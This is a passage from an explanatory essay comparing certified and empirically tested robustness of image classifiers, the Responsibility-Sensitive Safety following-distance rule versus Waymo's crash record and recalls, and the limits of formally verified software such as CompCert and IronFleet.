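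Even a good suite gives an average over ordinary test photographs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted hard cases. They chose the 1% of CIFAR-10 training photographs that seemed closest to a boundary between two labels, gave each the wrong one of those labels, and trained the network adversarially. A standard attack then succeeded on 36.8% of the photographs the network had classified correctly. On the planted photographs whose wrong label the network had learned, a change within the same size limit restored the original label in 91.1% of cases.

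This is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. The planted photographs had false labels, and the "attack" moved the network back to the right answer, which is probably easier than moving it away. But the result shows how far an average can be from the worst cases. Jung and Szyller also note that one adversarial example inside a certified radius would refute the certificate, whereas no single failure can refute a claim of 63% tested accuracy.

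Adversarial training has held up better than most tested defenses, and many of the leading models still use it. That record is a reason to expect its robustness scores to be roughly right, though a new attack could lower them.

### The price of smoothing

Noise hides detail, so smoothed models make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report the following results for a standard network called ResNet-50:

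| Noise level | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same type of network without any defense gets 75.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right. Adversarial training lowers accuracy too. A version trained against changes of up to 4 steps per value scored 62.8%, less than the smoothed network with the lowest noise. On CIFAR-10, the paper's adversarially trained network scored 82.1% on ordinary photographs, higher than the 62.1% for a network smoothed with noise level 0.5. An undefended network scored 95.2%.

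More noise allows larger certified radii but certifies fewer photographs at small ones. With 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81 times the noise level, or about 1.9 at a noise level of 0.5. In Nandy and colleagues' results for that noise level, certified accuracy is 3.4% at a radius of 1.75 and zero at 2.0.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this problem by using a second smoothed model to set the noise level for each image. The proof requires the noise level to stay the same throughout the certified radius, so the method certifies the noise level as well and adds the two chances of error. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6% to 20% relative to earlier adaptive methods at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, and took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

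Another improvement is to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it, so developers can use a network that wasn't trained on noisy pictures. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned copies differ more from the originals as the noise increases. They trained the classifier on the noise that most degrades its predictions, and reported higher certified accuracy on three data sets.

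Nandy and colleagues also describe smoothed models as significantly weaker against actual attacks than adversarially trained ones. Yet smoothing could certify very little about the adversarially trained network, because its accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 82.1% without noise to 16.1% with noise level 0.5. A small certificate can therefore mean that the proof method suits the network badly rather than that the network is easy to attack.

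To get both proved and tested robustness, Nandy and colleagues adapt an adversarially trained network to noise when computing the certificate but keep the original network's answer. This preserves the original network's resistance to attack, but the proof covers the majority vote of the adapted network, not the answer users receive.

In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing as a practical defense by attacking 200 ImageNet photographs with three methods that use only the model's outputs. To succeed, the attacks had to change the images by at least 30 times the certified radii. Part of that gap exists because the certificate is conservative, but part probably comes from the attacks, since an attacker with full access to the network could search more efficiently.

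Adding more noise increased the robustness that could be proved much more than it increased resistance to actual attacks. A noise level of 0.05 reduced accuracy by 3 points, while 0.15 reduced it by 12 points and gave little extra resistance. A network trained on noisy images and then smoothed did worse than the undefended network against one of the three attacks.

Using fewer copies also made the attacks harder, although certificates need many. With few copies, the model's predictions near a boundary vary from one query to the next, which disrupts the attacker's search. This advantage may not last because, like the defenses that failed in 2018, it obstructs the search without necessarily moving the nearest adversarial example further away.

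The model in use also differs slightly from the one in the proof, which takes a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the image. A real system uses a finite number of copies and abstains if the vote is too close. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. They warn that an attacker who stays just inside the radius may be able to force frequent abstentions. Abstentions can do harm when a system must always give an answer.

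### Certified and tested accuracy compared

Brau and colleagues report that the highest tested accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, achieved by a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million computer-generated pictures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists this network first on the RobustBench leaderboard, where the standard limit is 8 steps per value. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that accuracy would level off at about 90% and that closing the gap would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

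Some of the best recent certificates come from a method other than smoothing. A Lipschitz network has a known limit on how fast its scores can change as the picture changes. If the limit is L and the winning label leads the runner-up by a margin m, no change shorter than m/(L√2) can reverse the result. The certificate takes a single run of the network and involves no sampling error. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained the largest such networks so far:

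| Data set | Radius | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Lipschitz, 2026 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing, 2019 | 57% | 37% |

The certified 81.7% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the tested 74%, but it covers much smaller changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and changing each by 8 steps gives a total change of length 1.74, about 12 times the certified length of 0.14.

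A certificate with a radius of 1.75 would cover every change of up to 8 steps per value, so it can be compared with tests at that size. In Nandy and colleagues' table, the best method with one fixed noise level certifies 25.2% of CIFAR-10 photographs at that radius. The figure from testing, which attacks have so far failed to disprove, is 74%. The certified figure is several years older, and a proof designed for limits on each value might do better, but even a large improvement would leave a wide gap between the two.

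The last two rows of the table compare two kinds of guarantee. With smoothing, each photograph has up to a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate, but the 2019 version certified far more of ImageNet at radius 1.0 than the 2026 Lipschitz network. Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% error rate unacceptable where security is critical, but most users would probably accept that rate because the Lipschitz network misclassifies 59% of ordinary photographs in this setting.

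*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a 2026 study, reports both proved and tested robustness for the same models, though for network traffic rather than photographs. In its four comparisons, 91% to 100% of correct answers survived an attack, while certified accuracy was 59% to 82%. The study attributes the difference to the exact bound, which used only 200 noisy copies. The difference also arises because the survival figure leaves out inputs that the model already got wrong, and because the attacks were designed against a different model, which usually makes them weaker.

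### Outside the radius

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer will stay the same after small changes to the picture, but not that the answer is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a dog for a cat can receive a certificate for that mistake. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate, so a certificate can't show whether someone has already altered the picture. They give the example of a useless model that can certify everything because it returns the same answer for every input with 75% of the votes. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and that users may drop other protections when they see the word "guarantee".

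These radii exclude even some very small changes in brightness. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by one step out of 255 is a change of length 0.22, which is outside a radius of 0.14. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has about 150,000 values, so the same change has length 1.5, which is outside a radius of 1.0. Most networks would give the same answer after such a change, but these certificates don't guarantee it.

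Cullen and colleagues point out that certificates of this kind are also unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves every edge, which changes many pixel values by large amounts. Fog, snow and glare also cause large pixel changes, without any attacker. A developer worried about bad weather would learn more from testing the classifier on photographs taken in bad weather than from a certificate.

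Mistakes in the software can also invalidate the proof. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found serious errors in a published program for certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common way of estimating L also approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Both errors overstate the model's safety, which a guarantee is supposed to prevent.

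*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends narrow certificates on two main grounds. The first is that any model used where security matters must at least resist tiny changes. That requirement is reasonable, but a missing certificate doesn't prove that a model fails it, as the adversarially trained network shows. A regulator who demanded certificates would reject some models that no attack can fool.

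Second, proof ends the contest between attackers and defenders inside the radius, because no future attack there can succeed if the mathematics and the software are right. Attackers can still make larger or different changes, so the benefit depends on whether something else limits them to changes inside the radius. For example, a person checking the pictures might notice a larger change, but an automatic upload system probably would not.

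Whether smoothing is worth the lost accuracy depends mainly on how often people attack. The ImageNet network with noise level 0.25 loses about 8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Suppose that attackers stay within a radius of 0.5 and always fool the undefended network. The smoothed network classifies at least 49% of the attacked photographs correctly, and probably no more than 67%, so it makes fewer mistakes overall than the undefended network only if attackers have altered more than about 11% to 14% of the photographs it receives. If a mistake on an attacked photograph does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to between 1% and 2%. A filter for banned images, which people try to evade every day, might well be above that threshold, but a hospital scanner that sends its pictures straight to the model is probably below it.

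## Driverless cars: a distance rule and a crash record

Certificates for image classifiers cover changes so small that they rarely matter on a road. A more practical proof for driving shows that a car can't run into the one ahead if it keeps a certain distance and brakes whenever the gap becomes too short. The main alternative is to let a largely learned system drive and judge it by its crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a crash record that now covers more than 270 million driverless miles. The record includes every kind of crash on city streets, though mostly as an average, while the proof covers only one kind and depends on assumptions about braking.

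### The following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. A driver should also be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another. RSS aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes a crash. Avoiding all crashes is impossible, because a car surrounded by others on a highway can't stop them from hitting it.

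To see what distance the first rule requires, suppose two cars are both traveling at 30 m/s (67 mph) when the one in front brakes hard. The rear car takes 0.5 s to react, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

1. During the reaction time, the rear car covers up to 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s.
2. A car with speed v that brakes at a rate b stops in a distance of v²/(2b), so the rear car needs another 124.0 m.
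3. The lead car stops in 56.3 m.
4. The gap has to make up the difference, 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, which is about 83 m.

In general, the smallest safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\,\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the highest acceleration during it, b_min is the weakest braking by the rear car and b_max is the hardest braking by the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

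The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes too short, the car must start braking within the reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The distance formula allows for this response, so no collision can happen during it. Afterward the car is either at a safe distance or standing still, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short, so the guarantee covers a trip of any length.

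### What the assumptions cost

The table shows the example under different assumptions. The last column shows how many cars could pass along one lane in an hour at 30 m/s if each is 5 m long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Assumptions | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 83 m | 1,230 |
| Reaction time of 1 s | 111 m | 930 |
| Lead car brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 64 m | 1,560 |
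| Lead car can stop instantly | 139 m | 750 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 42 m | 2,310 |
| Icy road: rear car brakes at 2 m/s², lead car at 4 m/s² | 151 m | 690 |

A busy freeway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, so most of these settings would cause long delays if every car followed them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming harder braking by the lead car makes the proof apply more often, but that in the extreme case every car has to treat the one ahead as stationary. They want regulators to set the values because they define what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

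The 83 m gap leaves a large margin on a dry road. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², like the lead car, the safe distance would be only 21 m. The other three-quarters of the gap covers the possibility that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the lead car. Even if the lead car stopped instantly, which violates the assumptions, a car 83 m behind could avoid it by braking at about 7.3 m/s², which most cars can do on dry asphalt.

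On ice, the distance is too short instead of too long. A car that keeps 83 m when it needs 151 m has no guarantee, and the formula contains no check for this error. RSS allows different values for wet or icy roads, but then the proof depends on the car recognizing the ice.

### Tests and uses of the rule

Several studies have checked the logic of RSS. One of them, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that the RSS rule for following distance prevents collisions. The study then converted the model into code in a way that preserves the proof, and tested the code in simulation.

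A German rule of thumb is to keep a distance in meters equal to half the speed in km/h, which gives 54 m at this speed. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates an international standard for testing automated cars into formulas that a computer can check. It chose braking values that make the RSS distance roughly match the German rule, then used that distance to find dangerous moments in drone recordings of German highways. The American three-second rule gives 90 m, but *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in US recordings fell short of it by around 10% on average.

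In 2022, the engineering organization IEEE published a related standard, IEEE 2846. It lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should include about other road users but doesn't set numerical values for those assumptions, so two companies could both follow it and keep very different distances.

The main complaint about RSS is that it can be too cautious. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulated a method in which cars negotiate who goes first. Cars using this method completed noticeably more lane changes than cars using RSS, while remaining safe under the method's own assumptions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which supports RSS, agrees that preparing for the most extreme behavior by other drivers would worsen traffic flow and annoy them. None of these studies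 measured whether real cars crash less often when they follow the rule.

### Counting miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned to proof partly because they thought a convincing crash record would take too long to build. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and wanted driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that rate would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and in principle any change to the software would mean starting again.

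Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2016. Americans then died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a driverless fleet would have to drive 2.996/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

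Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give 30 million miles as the distance needed to show that driverless cars merely match human drivers. This figure looks much more hopeful because they assumed one death per million hours at 30 mph, which is three times the official rate per mile, and counted only the miles in which a human driver would cause one death on average. A fleet exactly that dangerous would have a 37% chance of completing those miles without a death.

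Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before release could not, on its own, show that driverless cars were safe. Waymo has since driven almost as many miles as they said were needed, mostly while carrying paying passengers.

### Waymo's record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's figures using the exact method for counts. They ignore uncertainty in the human rate, which makes little difference because that rate comes from billions of miles.

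| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, 841 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The count includes crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

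The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, for passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since busy areas have more crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because both cars in a collision between two human drivers contributed miles to the human total. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad.

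Waymo's correction for unreported crashes affects the result more than the statistical uncertainty does. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to include them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%, well below the interval of 79% to 85%. The correction is reasonable, but the interval doesn't account for error in it, and Waymo notes that underreporting may vary by location. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

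Waymo uses exact intervals, including Clopper-Pearson intervals for the percentage reductions. An approximate formula would give nearly the same answer for 183 crashes, but for only three serious crashes, the usual normal approximation would put the smallest plausible reduction at 89% instead of 85%. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. An exact interval for Atlanta includes rates up to nearly twice the human rate.

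Other comparisons broadly agree. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early analysis of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the estimate has hardly changed as the mileage has grown 38-fold. Newer cars don't explain the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the average driver and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest models.

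The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent group funded by insurers, found a smaller reduction, 68%, in police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo did worse than human drivers in one of the four cities, Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover later years and exclude minor collisions.

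Requiring proof before allowing these cars on the road would have caused a harmful false hold. The crash record implies that human drivers would have had about 841 more injury crashes over the same miles. But nobody could have known that figure in advance, and a worse system released on the same terms would have added crashes.

### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US death rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022. At that rate, there would be 3.6 deaths over Waymo's distance. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

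Zero to three of Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death could have been fatal. If none were, the exact 95% upper bound would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, slightly below the national death rate. With one it would be 1.75, and with three it would be 2.86. A single fatal crash, even one that another driver caused, would therefore leave open the possibility that Waymo's fatal crash rate is no lower than that of human drivers.

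Waymo may soon have driven enough miles to answer the question. If its true rate is 80% below the national one, 500 million miles would give Waymo about an 85% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. That is far fewer than Kalra and Paddock's billions of miles, because a large improvement is much easier to detect than a small one. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 and, at that pace, would reach 500 million in the second half of 2027.

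In the meantime, the evidence on deaths is indirect. A 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths makes a higher death rate unlikely, unless Waymo's few serious crashes are unusually deadly. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would object that a simulator may leave out the odd behavior that makes a new system dangerous, and that checking the simulator is as hard as checking the car.

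### Closed lanes

All these comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a separate analysis. In 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The cars had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

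The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety." The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. By the end of November, its only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

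Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the fall incidents, so they could not have affected a crash rate even if its analysis had included freeways. If one in ten of the roughly two dozen entries described here had injured a worker, adding those crashes would have changed the overall reduction from 82.1% to 81.9%. A dangerous fault can therefore go unnoticed in an average that is correct and precise.

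People had to look at individual events to find two other faults in Waymo's cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for school buses and then moved off while the buses' red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), also from NHTSA, describes cars that might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads.

The groups of five, seven and three cars entering closures on the same day suggest that the episodes were not isolated, although Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the company as calling them "largely isolated incidents." Every car runs much the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. There are no figures on how often human drivers enter closed lanes, but they don't all share the same fault. An exact interval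 for a crash rate assumes that crashes are independent, but a single software error could cause several in one night.

Software updates also complicate the crash record, because an update can introduce a new fault. Waymo nevertheless combines the miles from all its versions, as researchers usually do for safety technology. Conservative Bayesian inference could give some weight to a belief that an update is harmless, but the result would depend on that belief. Waymo says it tests each version against separate criteria before release and uses the crash record to check that process afterward, not to approve new software.

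### Whether a distance rule would have helped

RSS's following-distance rule would probably not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. It limits how close a car may get to the vehicle ahead, so it doesn't stop a car from entering an empty lane behind a row of cones. A car that moved into such a lane with plenty of room on all sides would satisfy RSS.

Once a car was inside, the rule could have prevented some collisions. A parked truck counts as a lead car with a speed of zero, so a car traveling at 30 m/s would have to start responding 139 m away. But the car would have to detect the truck at that distance, and a worker might step out from behind the truck when the car is much closer. The RSS rule about poor visibility is meant for such cases, but it requires someone to specify how fast a hidden person might step out.

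The car that tried to pass the police could have obeyed the distance rule while doing so, by keeping its distance from every patrol car. Engineers could add a rule against crossing a row of cones or overtaking police who are slowing traffic. They would then have a proof that the car never enters a closure it has recognized, but the proof would not cover a failure to recognize the closure, which was one of the two causes in the recall report. The other cause shows a risk of rules that always take priority, because a car that puts avoiding nearby vehicles above everything else might enter a closed lane to get away from one.

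On city streets, the rule might prevent some front-to-rear collisions, but only when Waymo's car is the one behind. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, and the reduction for them is only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo does not publish information about fault, and a cautious robotaxi that brakes early could well be the car in front in most of these crashes.

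### Simple controllers that override learned ones

A developer can combine a rule with a learned driver. In the simplex architecture, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally drives the car. A switch gives control to a second controller, which is simple enough to verify, before the car reaches a state from which the second controller could no longer prevent a crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites this design and a variant called certified control. In certified control, the complex controller has to submit evidence for its decision, such as sensor readings that show a clear lane, and a simple program checks that evidence.

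RSS fits this design well, with the safe distance as the switch and braking as the simple controller. In the example, the learned system drives without restriction while the gap is more than 83 m, and the braking controller takes over below that. The car is then guaranteed not to run into the car ahead, however badly the learned system drives, provided the sensors are right and the lead car brakes no harder than expected.

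*Vision Zero* (2019) proposes the same override for human drivers. It criticizes automatic emergency brakes that act only on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. If one car follows another at 36 km/h with a gap of 3 cm and is only 0.01 m/s faster, the time to collision is three seconds, so such a system might not react. According to the paper's full title, the proposal involves no loss of traffic throughput. Based on the table above, that is realistic only if the rear car can be relied on to brake fairly hard.

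An override is easiest to verify if it doesn't need to interpret the scene. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a lane-keeping system with a limit on how sharply it can steer. The limit works without cameras and prevents sudden swerves that a driver couldn't correct. The driver handles the gentler errors, so one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and ordinary road tests can demonstrate that rate. This arrangement fails once the driver is allowed to look away, because the car then has to detect every danger itself.

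The override then works only if the sensors do, and proofs about braking don't cover the sensors. Werling and colleagues reduce the problem by using a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and braking when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In their example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. If the misses are independent, the calculated chance that the system fails to brake is 1.1 in 100,000. Testing only the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many trials as the 1,000 in the example.

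Most of that reduction comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues do only for a first analysis. Suppose that heavy rain makes two sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. The true failure rate is then about ten times the calculated one, and a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on a similar combination of separate sensing systems when they say 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate sensing for a target of one death per billion hours.

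Restricting where the car drives can make the sensors' task easier. The BMW system that Werling and colleagues describe lets the driver look away only in highway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. With the braking values from the example, a car at 60 km/h must detect a stationary obstacle from 50 m away, compared with 139 m at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

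## Verified software and proposals to prove AI systems safe

The proofs about following distance cover a few equations for speed and braking. Formal verification extends this kind of proof to whole computer programs. It needs a specification, which defines exactly what the program must do or avoid, and a model of the surroundings, which lists the assumptions made about the hardware, inputs and anything else the program depends on. The proof shows that the program meets the specification in every situation the model allows. Another program usually checks each step.

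Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient a painkiller on request, up to a total of 10 mg. The program stores the total so far, t, which starts at 0. When the patient requests r mg, the pump delivers

$$d=\min(r,\;10-t)$$

and the program adds d to t. The specification is that the patient never receives more than 10 mg. The model assumes that the pump delivers exactly d, that the program never loses the value of t, that requests are never negative, and that the patient gets the drug from no other source. The proof is by induction. The total starts below the limit, and if t is at most 10 before a request, then d is at most 10 − t, so the new total is at most 10 as well.

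This covers every possible sequence of requests, including ones that no tester would think of. But if a power cut resets t to 0, the patient can receive another 10 mg. If a faulty keypad sends a request for −5 mg, t drops by 5 although the pump can't take the drug back, and the patient can end up with 15 mg. In both cases the proof is valid, but one of its assumptions is false. The specification can also be wrong. A limit of 10 mg may be too high for a child, and a pump that never delivers anything would satisfy the specification.

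### Compilers and random programs

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a correct program can silently produce wrong results. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve the program's meaning.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of testing CompCert and other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with only one correct result under the rules of the language. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the majority's was presumably wrong. They never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake on the same program.

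Researchers reported more than 325 compiler bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested, including several used for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert also had bugs, but in different places. Six mistranslations came from the front end, which prepares code for the verified steps and was unverified at the time. One gave the wrong result for a simple comparison between −1 and another number. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the processor. The model left out a 16-bit limit on a number in some instructions, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers too large to fit. A later program in the chain caught the error.

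Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in CompCert's verified optimization steps, although they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. After they reported bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, its main developer extended the proof to some of the faulty steps. The researchers then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations.

Testing also greatly improved compilers that had no proof. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, an early version of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, mistranslated 0.21% of them, and the newest version mistranslated 0.0002%. The rate fell partly because LLVM's developers had fixed bugs that Csmith found, so the low rate applies to the kind of programs Csmith generates, which contain no text strings or decimal fractions, for example. A proof covers every program within its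 specification, common or unusual.

### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Distributed systems store copies of the same data on several computers so that a service survives if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol to agree on the data, and programmers often make mistakes in writing it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, running the systems while causing network and disk faults, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

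| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its saved data before safely writing the replacement, so a crash in between lost everything saved |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the program that searches for proofs crashed, an IronFleet tool approved any code, even code that asserted a falsehood |

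Nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code made servers crash or hang, failures these systems are supposed to survive. One of those crashes happened in code generated from the verified part. That code ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none. They then read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use. Of 555 confirmed bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger, have many more features and have far more users reporting problems.

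A proof of the protocol alone would have prevented few of the 555 bugs. Storage and management tools accounted for 70% of them and the protocol for only 2%, though some of those 12 protocol bugs may have been among the most serious. Extending the proof to more components seems to help. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three prototypes, and its linking code had no known bugs.

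To confirm the gap in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the program no longer filtered out duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. Even so, deliberately breaking a program is an easy way to check whether its specification rules out a particular fault. Ordinary testing was also effective for the other problems, and a set of tests aimed at the edges of the proof detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

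### How often the proofs misled

The two studies cover four verified programs in total. No one found verified code in any of them that broke a property the proof covered. But all four had bugs that would surprise users who took "verified" to mean "correct," though not users who understood the limits of the guarantee.

Four programs are too few to give a reliable rate. If they were a random sample of verified programs, the exact 95% upper bound on the share with a mistake inside the proof would be 53%. The long searches in each program are better evidence that such mistakes are rare. Fonseca and colleagues also explain why they should be rare: a verified component can fail in a way the proof should exclude only if a programmer makes an error and a matching error in the specification or tools hides it.

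Nearly all the bugs made the software less safe than its proof implied, so relying on the proof alone would lead to a false release. An exact confidence interval can have the same problem if its tests aren't independent. But people can often find the weak assumptions in software by testing a few hundred lines of linking code, which is much easier than finding out whether a language model behaves differently in use.

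### Ranges instead of examples

A neural network is harder to verify than an ordinary program because it consists mostly of learned numbers, with no written reason for any of them. Verifiers therefore calculate what outputs are possible for a whole range of inputs.

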